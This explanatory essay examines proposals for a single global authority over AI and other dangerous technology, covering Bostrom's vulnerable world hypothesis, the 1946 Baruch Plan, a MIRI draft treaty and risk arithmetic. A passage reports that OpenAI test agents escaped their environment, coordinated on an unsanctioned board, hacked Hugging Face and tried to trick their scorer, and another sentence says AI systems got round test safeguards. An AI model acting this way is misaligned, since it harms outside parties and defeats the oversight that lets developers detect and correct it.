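# A single global authority over transformative technology: concentration of power and single points of failure

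## What a single global authority would be, and how it could fail

A single global authority over a technology is one decision-maker with effective power over that technology everywhere in the world. It needs no charter, so a company could be one if nobody could refuse its terms. A council that large states can ignore does not qualify, whatever its charter says. In 1946 the United States proposed such an authority to the United Nations (UN), in the form of an international agency that would own or manage all dangerous work on atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and each country built up its own arsenal. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has since revived the idea.

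Supporters of a single global authority mostly want it to govern transformative technologies, which are those that could change the world's economy or balance of power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, or devastate civilisation. Nuclear weapons qualify because of their destructive power, and advanced AI may meet both criteria. President Donald Trump, who opposes global control of AI, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI was "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Much of the debate concerns two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. At either level, builders face the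 problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

### Four forms

A world state would be a government above all other governments, with its own courts, taxes and armed forces. Controlling dangerous technology would be one of its many duties. No world state has ever existed. The UN comes closest, but it mostly advises and coordinates governments that keep their own armies.

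A treaty body with enforcement power would leave states' authority unchanged except in one field. Member governments would give up the right to decide for themselves about, say, training very large AI models, and the body could hold them to this through sanctions, control over a scarce input such as advanced chips, or, as a last resort, force. Existing treaty bodies mostly lack such means. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report that a state has broken its obligations on nuclear material, but the UN Security Council then decides what to do, and any of its five permanent members can veto a response.

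Under a single international project, governments would build the technology themselves in one shared laboratory and ban all rival work. The ban would make the laboratory an authority. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) describes a proposal by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model together, as an alternative to dependence on the United States or China. Such a project would add another developer without giving it authority over the others.

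The remaining form is dominance, which needs no agreement. One country or company might get so far ahead in a technology that everyone else has to accept its decisions. Some writers even argue that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one could oppose. It might contain a great variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

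The term "singleton" fits the four forms only loosely. A treaty body that governed only AI would have no say over taxes or borders, so it might not meet Bostrom's definition even though it would be a single global authority over AI. Bostrom would also count a world with nobody in charge as a singleton if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if one self-enforcing moral code spread to everyone.

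Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. This history is weak evidence, because nearly every large empire has also broken up, and the UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. His argument from technology is stronger. He reasoned that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, and such a lead would not depend on any long trend in how societies organise themselves.

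### Four powers

Authorities of the same form can have very different powers. The mildest is the power to inspect, which lets an authority enter data centres, count chips, test models and report the findings, but not stop anyone. If its reports are wrong, governments that rely on them will make mistakes, but each can still seek a second opinion and act on it. The chief danger is theft, because inspectors see secrets and a spy among them might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

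If the authority can forbid a technology, its mistakes bind everyone. A ban that is too broad deprives the whole world of any good the technology would have done, and a ban against an unwilling state has to be backed by force. One advantage of a general ban is that it applies to everyone alike, so outsiders can see whether the authority is sticking to it.

A power to license removes that safeguard. A licence is an exception to a ban, and officials choose who gets one, on grounds that outsiders may find hard to judge. Applicants with billions at stake have a strong incentive to try to influence those officials. Licensing still has serious advocates, including Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called for licences both before companies develop AI systems and before they release them,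 a halt to recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and the exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre addressed these demands to every country separately. When countries license separately, a company that one regulator wrongly refuses can apply to another, and a country can keep out a model that its neighbour wrongly approved. A single global licensing office would not guarantee either correction.

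An authority that owns and operates the technology has direct control over something dangerous. A corrupt licensing office can favour a company, but the corrupt owner of the world's only superintelligence would not need a company to use it, and might not need the support of its member governments.

Each power is riskier than the one before it, partly because it tends to require the milder ones. A monopoly on building AI requires a ban on rivals, and nobody can enforce a ban without inspection. The ranking is rough, though, because a body that bombs data centres to uphold a prohibition could do more harm than one that runs a modest shared laboratory.

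### How it could fail

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. Many cars up to the 1960s had one hydraulic brake circuit for all four wheels, so one leaking hose could leave the driver with no foot brake. Manufacturers then split the system into two circuits, so a leak now removes only some of the braking power. But both circuits use the same kind of fluid, and on a long mountain descent hot brakes can boil it in both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. Governments can fail this way too, because twenty independent regulators who all trust one faulty test will all approve the same dangerous model.

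Whether a global authority would be a single point of failure depends on whether national safety agencies keep operating beside it. If they do, its collapse would be a serious loss, but they could continue their work. If it has replaced them, no other body is left to catch its errors. In Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a country is badly run, its people and firms may be able to leave, which political economists call exit, and better-run states can overtake it, intervene in it or serve as a model for its reformers. A badly run world authority would face none of these checks, because there would be no states outside it. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody, inside or outside, can change once it is established.

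An authority can fail in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. First, it may break down because its members deadlock, its budget runs out, a war keeps its inspectors at home, or hackers disable its monitoring. People outside the authority usually notice a breakdown, but they are in danger until they can replace what they have lost, and a state that gave up its own safety agency years ago cannot rebuild one in a week.

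The authority may also err in good faith, when honest and competent officials approve something dangerous or forbid something valuable. Such errors are easy to imagine with AI, because officials have to judge a system by testing it. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president, a group of national leaders warned that capable AI systems had recently got round the safeguards of their tests. An examiner could follow every procedure and still pass a badly aligned model. With only one examiner in the world, no differing verdict would raise suspicion, and the mistake might stay hidden until the model did harm.

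A narrow group could also capture the authority and use it for their own ends, through lobbying, bribery, appointment, ideology or force. A captured authority can still be very efficient at carrying out inspections and enforcing bans, but it does so for that group's benefit. Honest officials who discover a mistake will normally want to correct it, whereas the people who run a captured body want to keep things as they are. If the authority is a dominant country or company, a narrow group may hold the power from the start.

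In practice these failures overlap. An underfunded inspectorate may borrow experts and data from the companies it inspects, and gradually be captured by them. The remedies also conflict. Secure funds, a permanent staff and the right to overrule objectors make an authority less likely to break down, but also more valuable to whoever captures it.

### The position in December 2026

No single global authority over AI exists in any of the four forms. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up both a scientific panel to assess the risks of AI and a "global dialogue" in which governments discuss rules for AI. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body has any of the four powers.

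According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked in September for mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable of their day, and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. At the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and compared the task to controlling nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Trump, speaking at the same assembly, rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. The next day they briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards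 for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

A week after that speech, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the accord concerns AI in general and not only systems beyond human ability. It covers six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and the companies choose their own auditors. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

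The European Union has legal power over AI companies, but only in its own market. Its AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. A company that finds the terms intolerable can withdraw from the EU market and continue to operate elsewhere.

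Wider agreements are so far only declarations. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Britain wants to follow this with a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement names no body that would enforce these aims.

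Advocates of a single authority argue that some technologies are too dangerous to leave in many hands. Some start from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture that some level of technology will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Critics answer that a failure of the authority would affect everyone, that narrow interests would capture such a valuable office, and that a bad global government might never end. Some critics would spread control among many holders who can check and outlast one another. Others would accept a global authority if its powers were few and divided among separate bodies.

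## The case for one authority over dangerous technology

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful ones). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. He also sees no way to put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

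Bostrom's example of luck is the nuclear bomb. To build one, a state needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Physicists could not be sure of this in 1933, when Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found an easier way, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The American government might have banned nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without spreading the secret. Some of the physicists it put out of work would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating the world's glass would have taken too long. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists still blow up many cities, and the police execute people on the spot for owning forbidden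 materials.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this story, is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features. First, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that over 99 per cent of people condemn. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Most people and governments act largely from self-interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

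Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government.

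### Four types of vulnerability

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction. The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

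In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect the other to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, partly because nobody could find all of its missile submarines. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side fired first would have escaped almost unharmed, or at least might have believed so. Either side could then have attacked because it feared that the other, equally afraid, would strike first, even if neither government wanted war. Bostrom adds in a note that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

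A Type-2b vulnerability needs no powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that ordinary driving, heating and farming would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Each person would contribute very little to the warming and would still gain from the activities that caused it.

Type 0 covers hidden risks, where well-meaning people use a technology believing it is safe and destroy civilisation by accident. A physics experiment might set off a process that turns ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroys the Earth. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Type 0 gives little support to the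 case for a single authority. By Bostrom's definition, the people involved would have gone ahead even if perfectly coordinated, so a world government with the same scientific advice would have made the same mistake.

### Why softer remedies leave gaps

Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A country might, for example, discourage new ways of enriching uranium with lasers and fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This delays the danger, but not for long if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

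Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 dangers. Halving the number of would-be destroyers prevents a disaster only if the original group was large enough to cause it and the remaining half is too small. Nobody knows how many people it would take, so Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude (one, ten, a hundred and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the group covers roughly 0.3 of an order of magnitude. It therefore removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the possibilities span three orders and 5 per cent if they span six, which matches the range Bostrom gives. Persuasion is more promising in a nuclear stand-off, where changing the minds of two governments might be enough. It is unlikely to work in the climate case, because Bostrom suspects that half the world would take a harmful action to save less than 1 per cent of their income.

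He also finds a flaw in each of the more specific remedies. Censors cannot stop somebody else from rediscovering a secret, and export controls are useless when the ingredients are common household items. The threat of prison does not deter a person who wants to die in the attempt. One developer's caution achieves little if careless rivals are close behind.

The remaining options are policing and global governance. Near-perfect policing could deal with nuclear weapons that were easy to make, while a body able to overrule states could forbid a first strike or force every country to cut its emissions. Some dangers would require both. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it declined because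 its constitution protects privacy. This is why his argument extends beyond national police forces to a power above all governments.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far the policing might have to go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends any that suggest suspicious activity to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. With 8 billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. He did not add up the cost of any real equipment, so the $140 is an example of an affordable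 price rather than a forecast.

Bostrom does not recommend what this vignette describes, though readers can easily think he does. The scientist Michael Nielsen calls it "Bostrom's proposal" in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and his list of drawbacks includes the danger that a world government would be a single point of failure.

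The authority Bostrom describes would need only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle the few disputes between states that could otherwise end in devastation. It would not need to manage trade or schools. Bostrom also says that a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would in theory be enough, without a treaty or consent. His argument therefore does not favour a democratic world body over dominance by one superpower.

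The case for one authority favours starting early. Both sides in the Cold War knew that nuclear war could kill them, yet after decades of talks they had agreed to only limited disarmament. A biological discovery might leave far less time to reach agreement, perhaps days between a journal article and the first attack. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby.

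### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and several colleagues had described a related problem in 2016, the unilateralist's curse, which affects people with good intentions. Suppose that several laboratories have each worked out how to make a dangerous virus, and each wants to publish only if doing so would do more good than harm. Their evidence differs, so they reach different estimates of the good and harm. The laboratory with the most optimistic estimate publishes, and the method becomes public even if all the others hold back.

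The more actors who can take a harmful step alone, the more likely it is that one will. If each laboratory has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing harmful research, the chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent with ten laboratories and 92 per cent with fifty. These figures are too high for laboratories that talk to one another and share evidence, because their mistakes are not independent.

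A vote could prevent the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic laboratory would no longer decide for everyone. But a vote works only if someone can enforce the result, and when the laboratories are in many countries, the enforcer needs power across borders. Requiring unanimous approval would create the opposite problem. If fifty governments must all approve a useful vaccine, the most pessimistic one decides, and the world may never get it.

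### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of Bostrom's article in November 2018 with a post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson complained that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of strong governance but not for new dangers. Bostrom had said he would leave the drawbacks aside because they were already well known. That is a reasonable way to limit an article but a weak reply to Hanson, because a world government with future surveillance technology might go wrong in ways nobody has yet described.

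Hanson also doubted that the world is getting more vulnerable. He had seen no data series showing that individuals and small groups were doing more damage over time with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quoted Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had found that a Kalashnikov and a nuclear bomb score about the same per dollar on an index of lethality. Sandberg noted that the heavier weapons also need large support teams.

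This evidence should make a Type-1 disaster in the near future seem less likely, but it does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet. A black ball of this type would be an invention that removed the need for a support team, and past trends may not reveal such an invention in advance. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1938. The hypothesis also covers first strikes and runaway warming, which do not depend on small groups.

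Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers avoid basing general rules on freakish cases, and he feared that policy based on unlikely disasters would go wrong in the same way. A defender of Bostrom can answer that an irreversible disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. But a permanent world tyranny would also be irreversible, so the same argument supports taking that risk seriously, and extreme cases alone cannot settle whether a global authority is justified.

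Nielsen is more sympathetic. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a friendly one, in which devastating capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He assumed for most of his life that the world is friendly, and he thinks most people in science and technology still assume this without having argued for it. He thinks the dispute depends on whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap instructions for building something catastrophic. He doubts anyone can test this in the usual way, because the claim covers every technology people might ever invent. But some dangers look absurd until someone understands the science. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust, where fire is almost unknown. Its inhabitants would laugh at the idea of a burning desert until they learned enough chemistry to set one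 alight with a spark and a little oxygen.

Nielsen resists the remedy. He suspects that there are alternatives to constant worldwide surveillance, but he does not say what they are. If surveillance does prove necessary, he wants researchers to design a kind that is "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are today. He is encouraged that designers have plenty of obvious improvements to try, since most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and no effective competition. But he also calls surveillance a natural monopoly, and if he is right, a worldwide system could hardly have competition.

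In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that instead of drawing balls from the urn blindly, engineers could map possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and leave them alone. Such a map might help, but it would also be a list of the most dangerous things to build, and in some cases most of the work of making a weapon is finding out that it is possible. Ćirković also questions the Panopticon. He believes that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy the world, so heavy surveillance might create more of the people it is supposed to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which makes the idea vivid but does not show how often this happens.

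### The plans of 1946

The American attempt to put atomic energy under one authority began in January 1946, when Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Acheson got help from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The board produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Its main author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

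The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) therefore proposed replacing these owners with an Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and keep surveying for new ones. It would release small amounts to individual countries for peaceful purposes. The United States would lose its atomic monopoly, but the consultants argued that the monopoly would end anyway and that their plan would only end it sooner.

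Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the text of his speech, gives the authority control or ownership of all dangerous atomic activities and the power to inspect and license the rest. Only the authority could study atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than any government in order to recognise cheating. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so the discovery of one outside the authority's control would be an "unambiguous danger signal".

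Baruch wanted much tougher enforcement than the consultants had recommended, including automatic punishment for violations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He also wanted to suspend the five great powers' veto in the UN Security Council, but only for atomic violations. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

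Soviet diplomats objected that a majority led by the United States would run the authority. Most UN members at the time sided with Washington, and without a veto the Soviet Union could have lost every vote on who might enter its territory and how to punish it. It would also have had to open its mines while the Americans still held the only bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing the order, so that states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 31 December. The Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and by early 1947 the plan had no prospect of taking effect, according to a US Energy Department history, *International Control* (OSTI).

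Even a better draft of the Baruch Plan might have failed. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* (Digital Archive) show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The history since then, without a single global authority, gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether one is needed. The superpowers built up 70,000 warheads and, by some accounts, avoided nuclear war only through luck. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states now have them.

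### A treaty against superintelligence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside investigators into its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

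OpenAI did not know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents, which had also broken into several other services.

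For advocates of a single authority, the incident shows how one developer's mistake can harm people who had no say in the risk. Hugging Face could not have inspected OpenAI's test or refused exposure to it. Andrea Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urged governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". The incident supports outside supervision of dangerous tests more clearly than it supports a global supervisor, because the United States could have regulated an American company by itself. It also gives opponents of a single authority some support, because an independent company discovered the breach before the developer that caused it did.

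A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, goes much further than supervision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they do not think one country can remove the risk alone. They estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until alignment is solved, possibly for decades. The two countries would at first be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

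The treaty would limit the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Historically, that amount has fallen to a third each year. If that continued for five years, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP with about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the threshold for approval.

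Training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, so cheating would be easier to detect than with Bostrom's glass and batteries. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. Officials would track new chips from the factory, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, while American and Chinese intelligence agencies each made their own checks. Scher and colleagues admit that a new kind of AI needing far fewer chips could make these checks ineffective, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet has the political will to sign.

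Members could use sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force against a country or company that tried to build superintelligence anyway. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that members would have to limit harm to bystanders, publicly explain their actions and stop when the project stopped. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it didn't leave with the means to build superintelligence.

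Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that gathers chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it to "perhaps 1-10 individuals". This comparison is persuasive only if somebody would otherwise build an aligned superintelligence fairly soon. To guard against government abuse, they suggest controls shared between countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

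MIRI's draft treaty has less to say about what Washington and Beijing might do to other countries. Its council would review any military strike to judge whether it was necessary and proportionate, but the council decides by consensus, so the country that carried out the strike could presumably block a finding against itself. Baruch would have abolished the veto for atomic violations, which Moscow would not accept. MIRI's draft gives both leading powers a veto, which may make it easier for them to sign. If one of them broke the treaty, the council could do nothing without that country's consent, and the other would have to act alone.

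## The argument that one failure would reach everyone

In his article on the vulnerable world, Bostrom also writes that the remedy of global governance could reduce useful competition and variety among states, "creating a world order with single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or an interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the new rulers could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He adds that a world government would be further from ordinary people than a national one, and might become sluggish or drift away from the public interest without anyone seizing it.

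Bostrom's main worry is therefore capture, but the argument also applies to breakdowns and honest mistakes. Most of the damage from a national body's failure stays in one country, while a global body's failure harms every country. This does not prove that the world is safer with many bodies, since some disasters spread worldwide after a single failure anywhere.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave economists the terms for this difference. He was writing about public goods, benefits that a whole community shares, such as flood protection. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides, while under a best-shot rule it gets as much as its most successful member provides. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with a city under attack. If the city has one wall, its safety depends on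 the lowest stretch, but if it has several, only the highest wall matters.

The two rules lead to opposite conclusions about a single authority, and a simple probability calculation shows the size of the difference. A holder here is anyone with separate control over a technology or over decisions about it, such as a government, a laboratory or a regulator. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the chance that a government will mishandle a transformative technology, let alone the chance that a world authority would. The results therefore show how risk depends on the number of holders, not how large the risk is. Each probability covers the same fixed period, say ten years.

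### Disasters that any one holder can cause

Suppose that ten governments each keep a germ that could start a worldwide pandemic, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of letting it escape. Any one government avoids an accident with probability 0.99. If the accidents are independent, so that one government's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely, the probability that all ten avoid one is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. The probability of at least one escape is the remainder, 0.096, or 9.6 per cent. For N holders who each fail with probability p, the formula is:

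risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a hundred governments, the risk would be 63 per cent. An authority that took over all the stocks from the original ten would make the world safer as long as its risk stayed below 9.6 per cent, so it could be nine times as accident-prone as each government it replaced. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, with overconfident judgements in place of accidents.

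An authority that only inspects national laboratories reduces p and leaves N unchanged. If its inspectors prevent nine accidents in ten, each government's risk falls to 0.1 per cent and the total falls to about 1 per cent. If the inspectorate then collapsed, the total would return to its original level of 9.6 per cent. The world would be worse off than without inspectors only if governments had relaxed their own precautions in the meantime, or if inspectors had leaked what they learned.

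These formulas treat p as fixed, but people choose how careful to be. In Varian's model of a weakest-link system, nobody gains by taking more care than the least careful member, so the member with the least to gain per unit of effort sets the level for everyone. When care is harder for some members than for others, adding members makes the system less reliable, because a newcomer may find it harder still. When all members are identical, adding more does no harm, and in the best equilibrium they take as much care as a central planner would choose. A global authority over germs therefore has most to offer when some countries cannot afford secure laboratories or do not much care about them. Richer countries might deal with the first problem by paying for better laboratory security.

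Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by less in weakest-link problems than it does for ordinary public goods, because each person's lapse can ruin the result for everyone. He used this to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters. But the explanation applies to people who want the community to survive, and the would-be destroyers in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual do not.

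### Disasters that need every holder to fail

Suppose a company may release an AI model only after three regulators have each approved it, and each regulator has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent (in general, p^N for N regulators that each miss it with probability p). A single authority with the same skill would miss the fault 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often.

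The political scientist Jonathan Bendor used this reasoning to defend overlapping government agencies, which reformers often see as waste. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each circuit fails 1 time in 10, both fail together only 1 time in 100.

A single authority would probably be better than any one of the three regulators it replaced, since it could hire the best examiners from all of them. But to match the three together, it would have to cut its error rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and few organisations improve that much by merging.

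Requiring three regulators to approve a model also makes wrongful refusals more likely. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a harmless and useful model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Preventing a wrongful approval is then a best-shot problem, because one alert examiner is enough, while avoiding a wrongful refusal is a weakest-link problem, because all three must judge correctly. If the regulators instead govern three separate markets, a wrongful refusal keeps the model out of only one of them, but a wrongful approval in any of them may be enough to cause the disaster.

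Free riding is a more serious difficulty. Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls especially far short under the best-shot rule. In Varian's version, only the member with the most to gain relative to the cost makes any effort, and the rest rely on it. Three regulators might become one that tests models and two that copy its verdicts. The risk would then be 10 per cent, while people believed it was 0.1 per cent.

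### Failures with a shared cause

Regulators who all work hard can still make the same mistake. Engineers have to deal with this problem when they design backup systems for nuclear power stations. The simplest method in a handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that disable every component of the same group at once. The rest comes from causes that affect one component alone:

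p = (1 − β)p + βp

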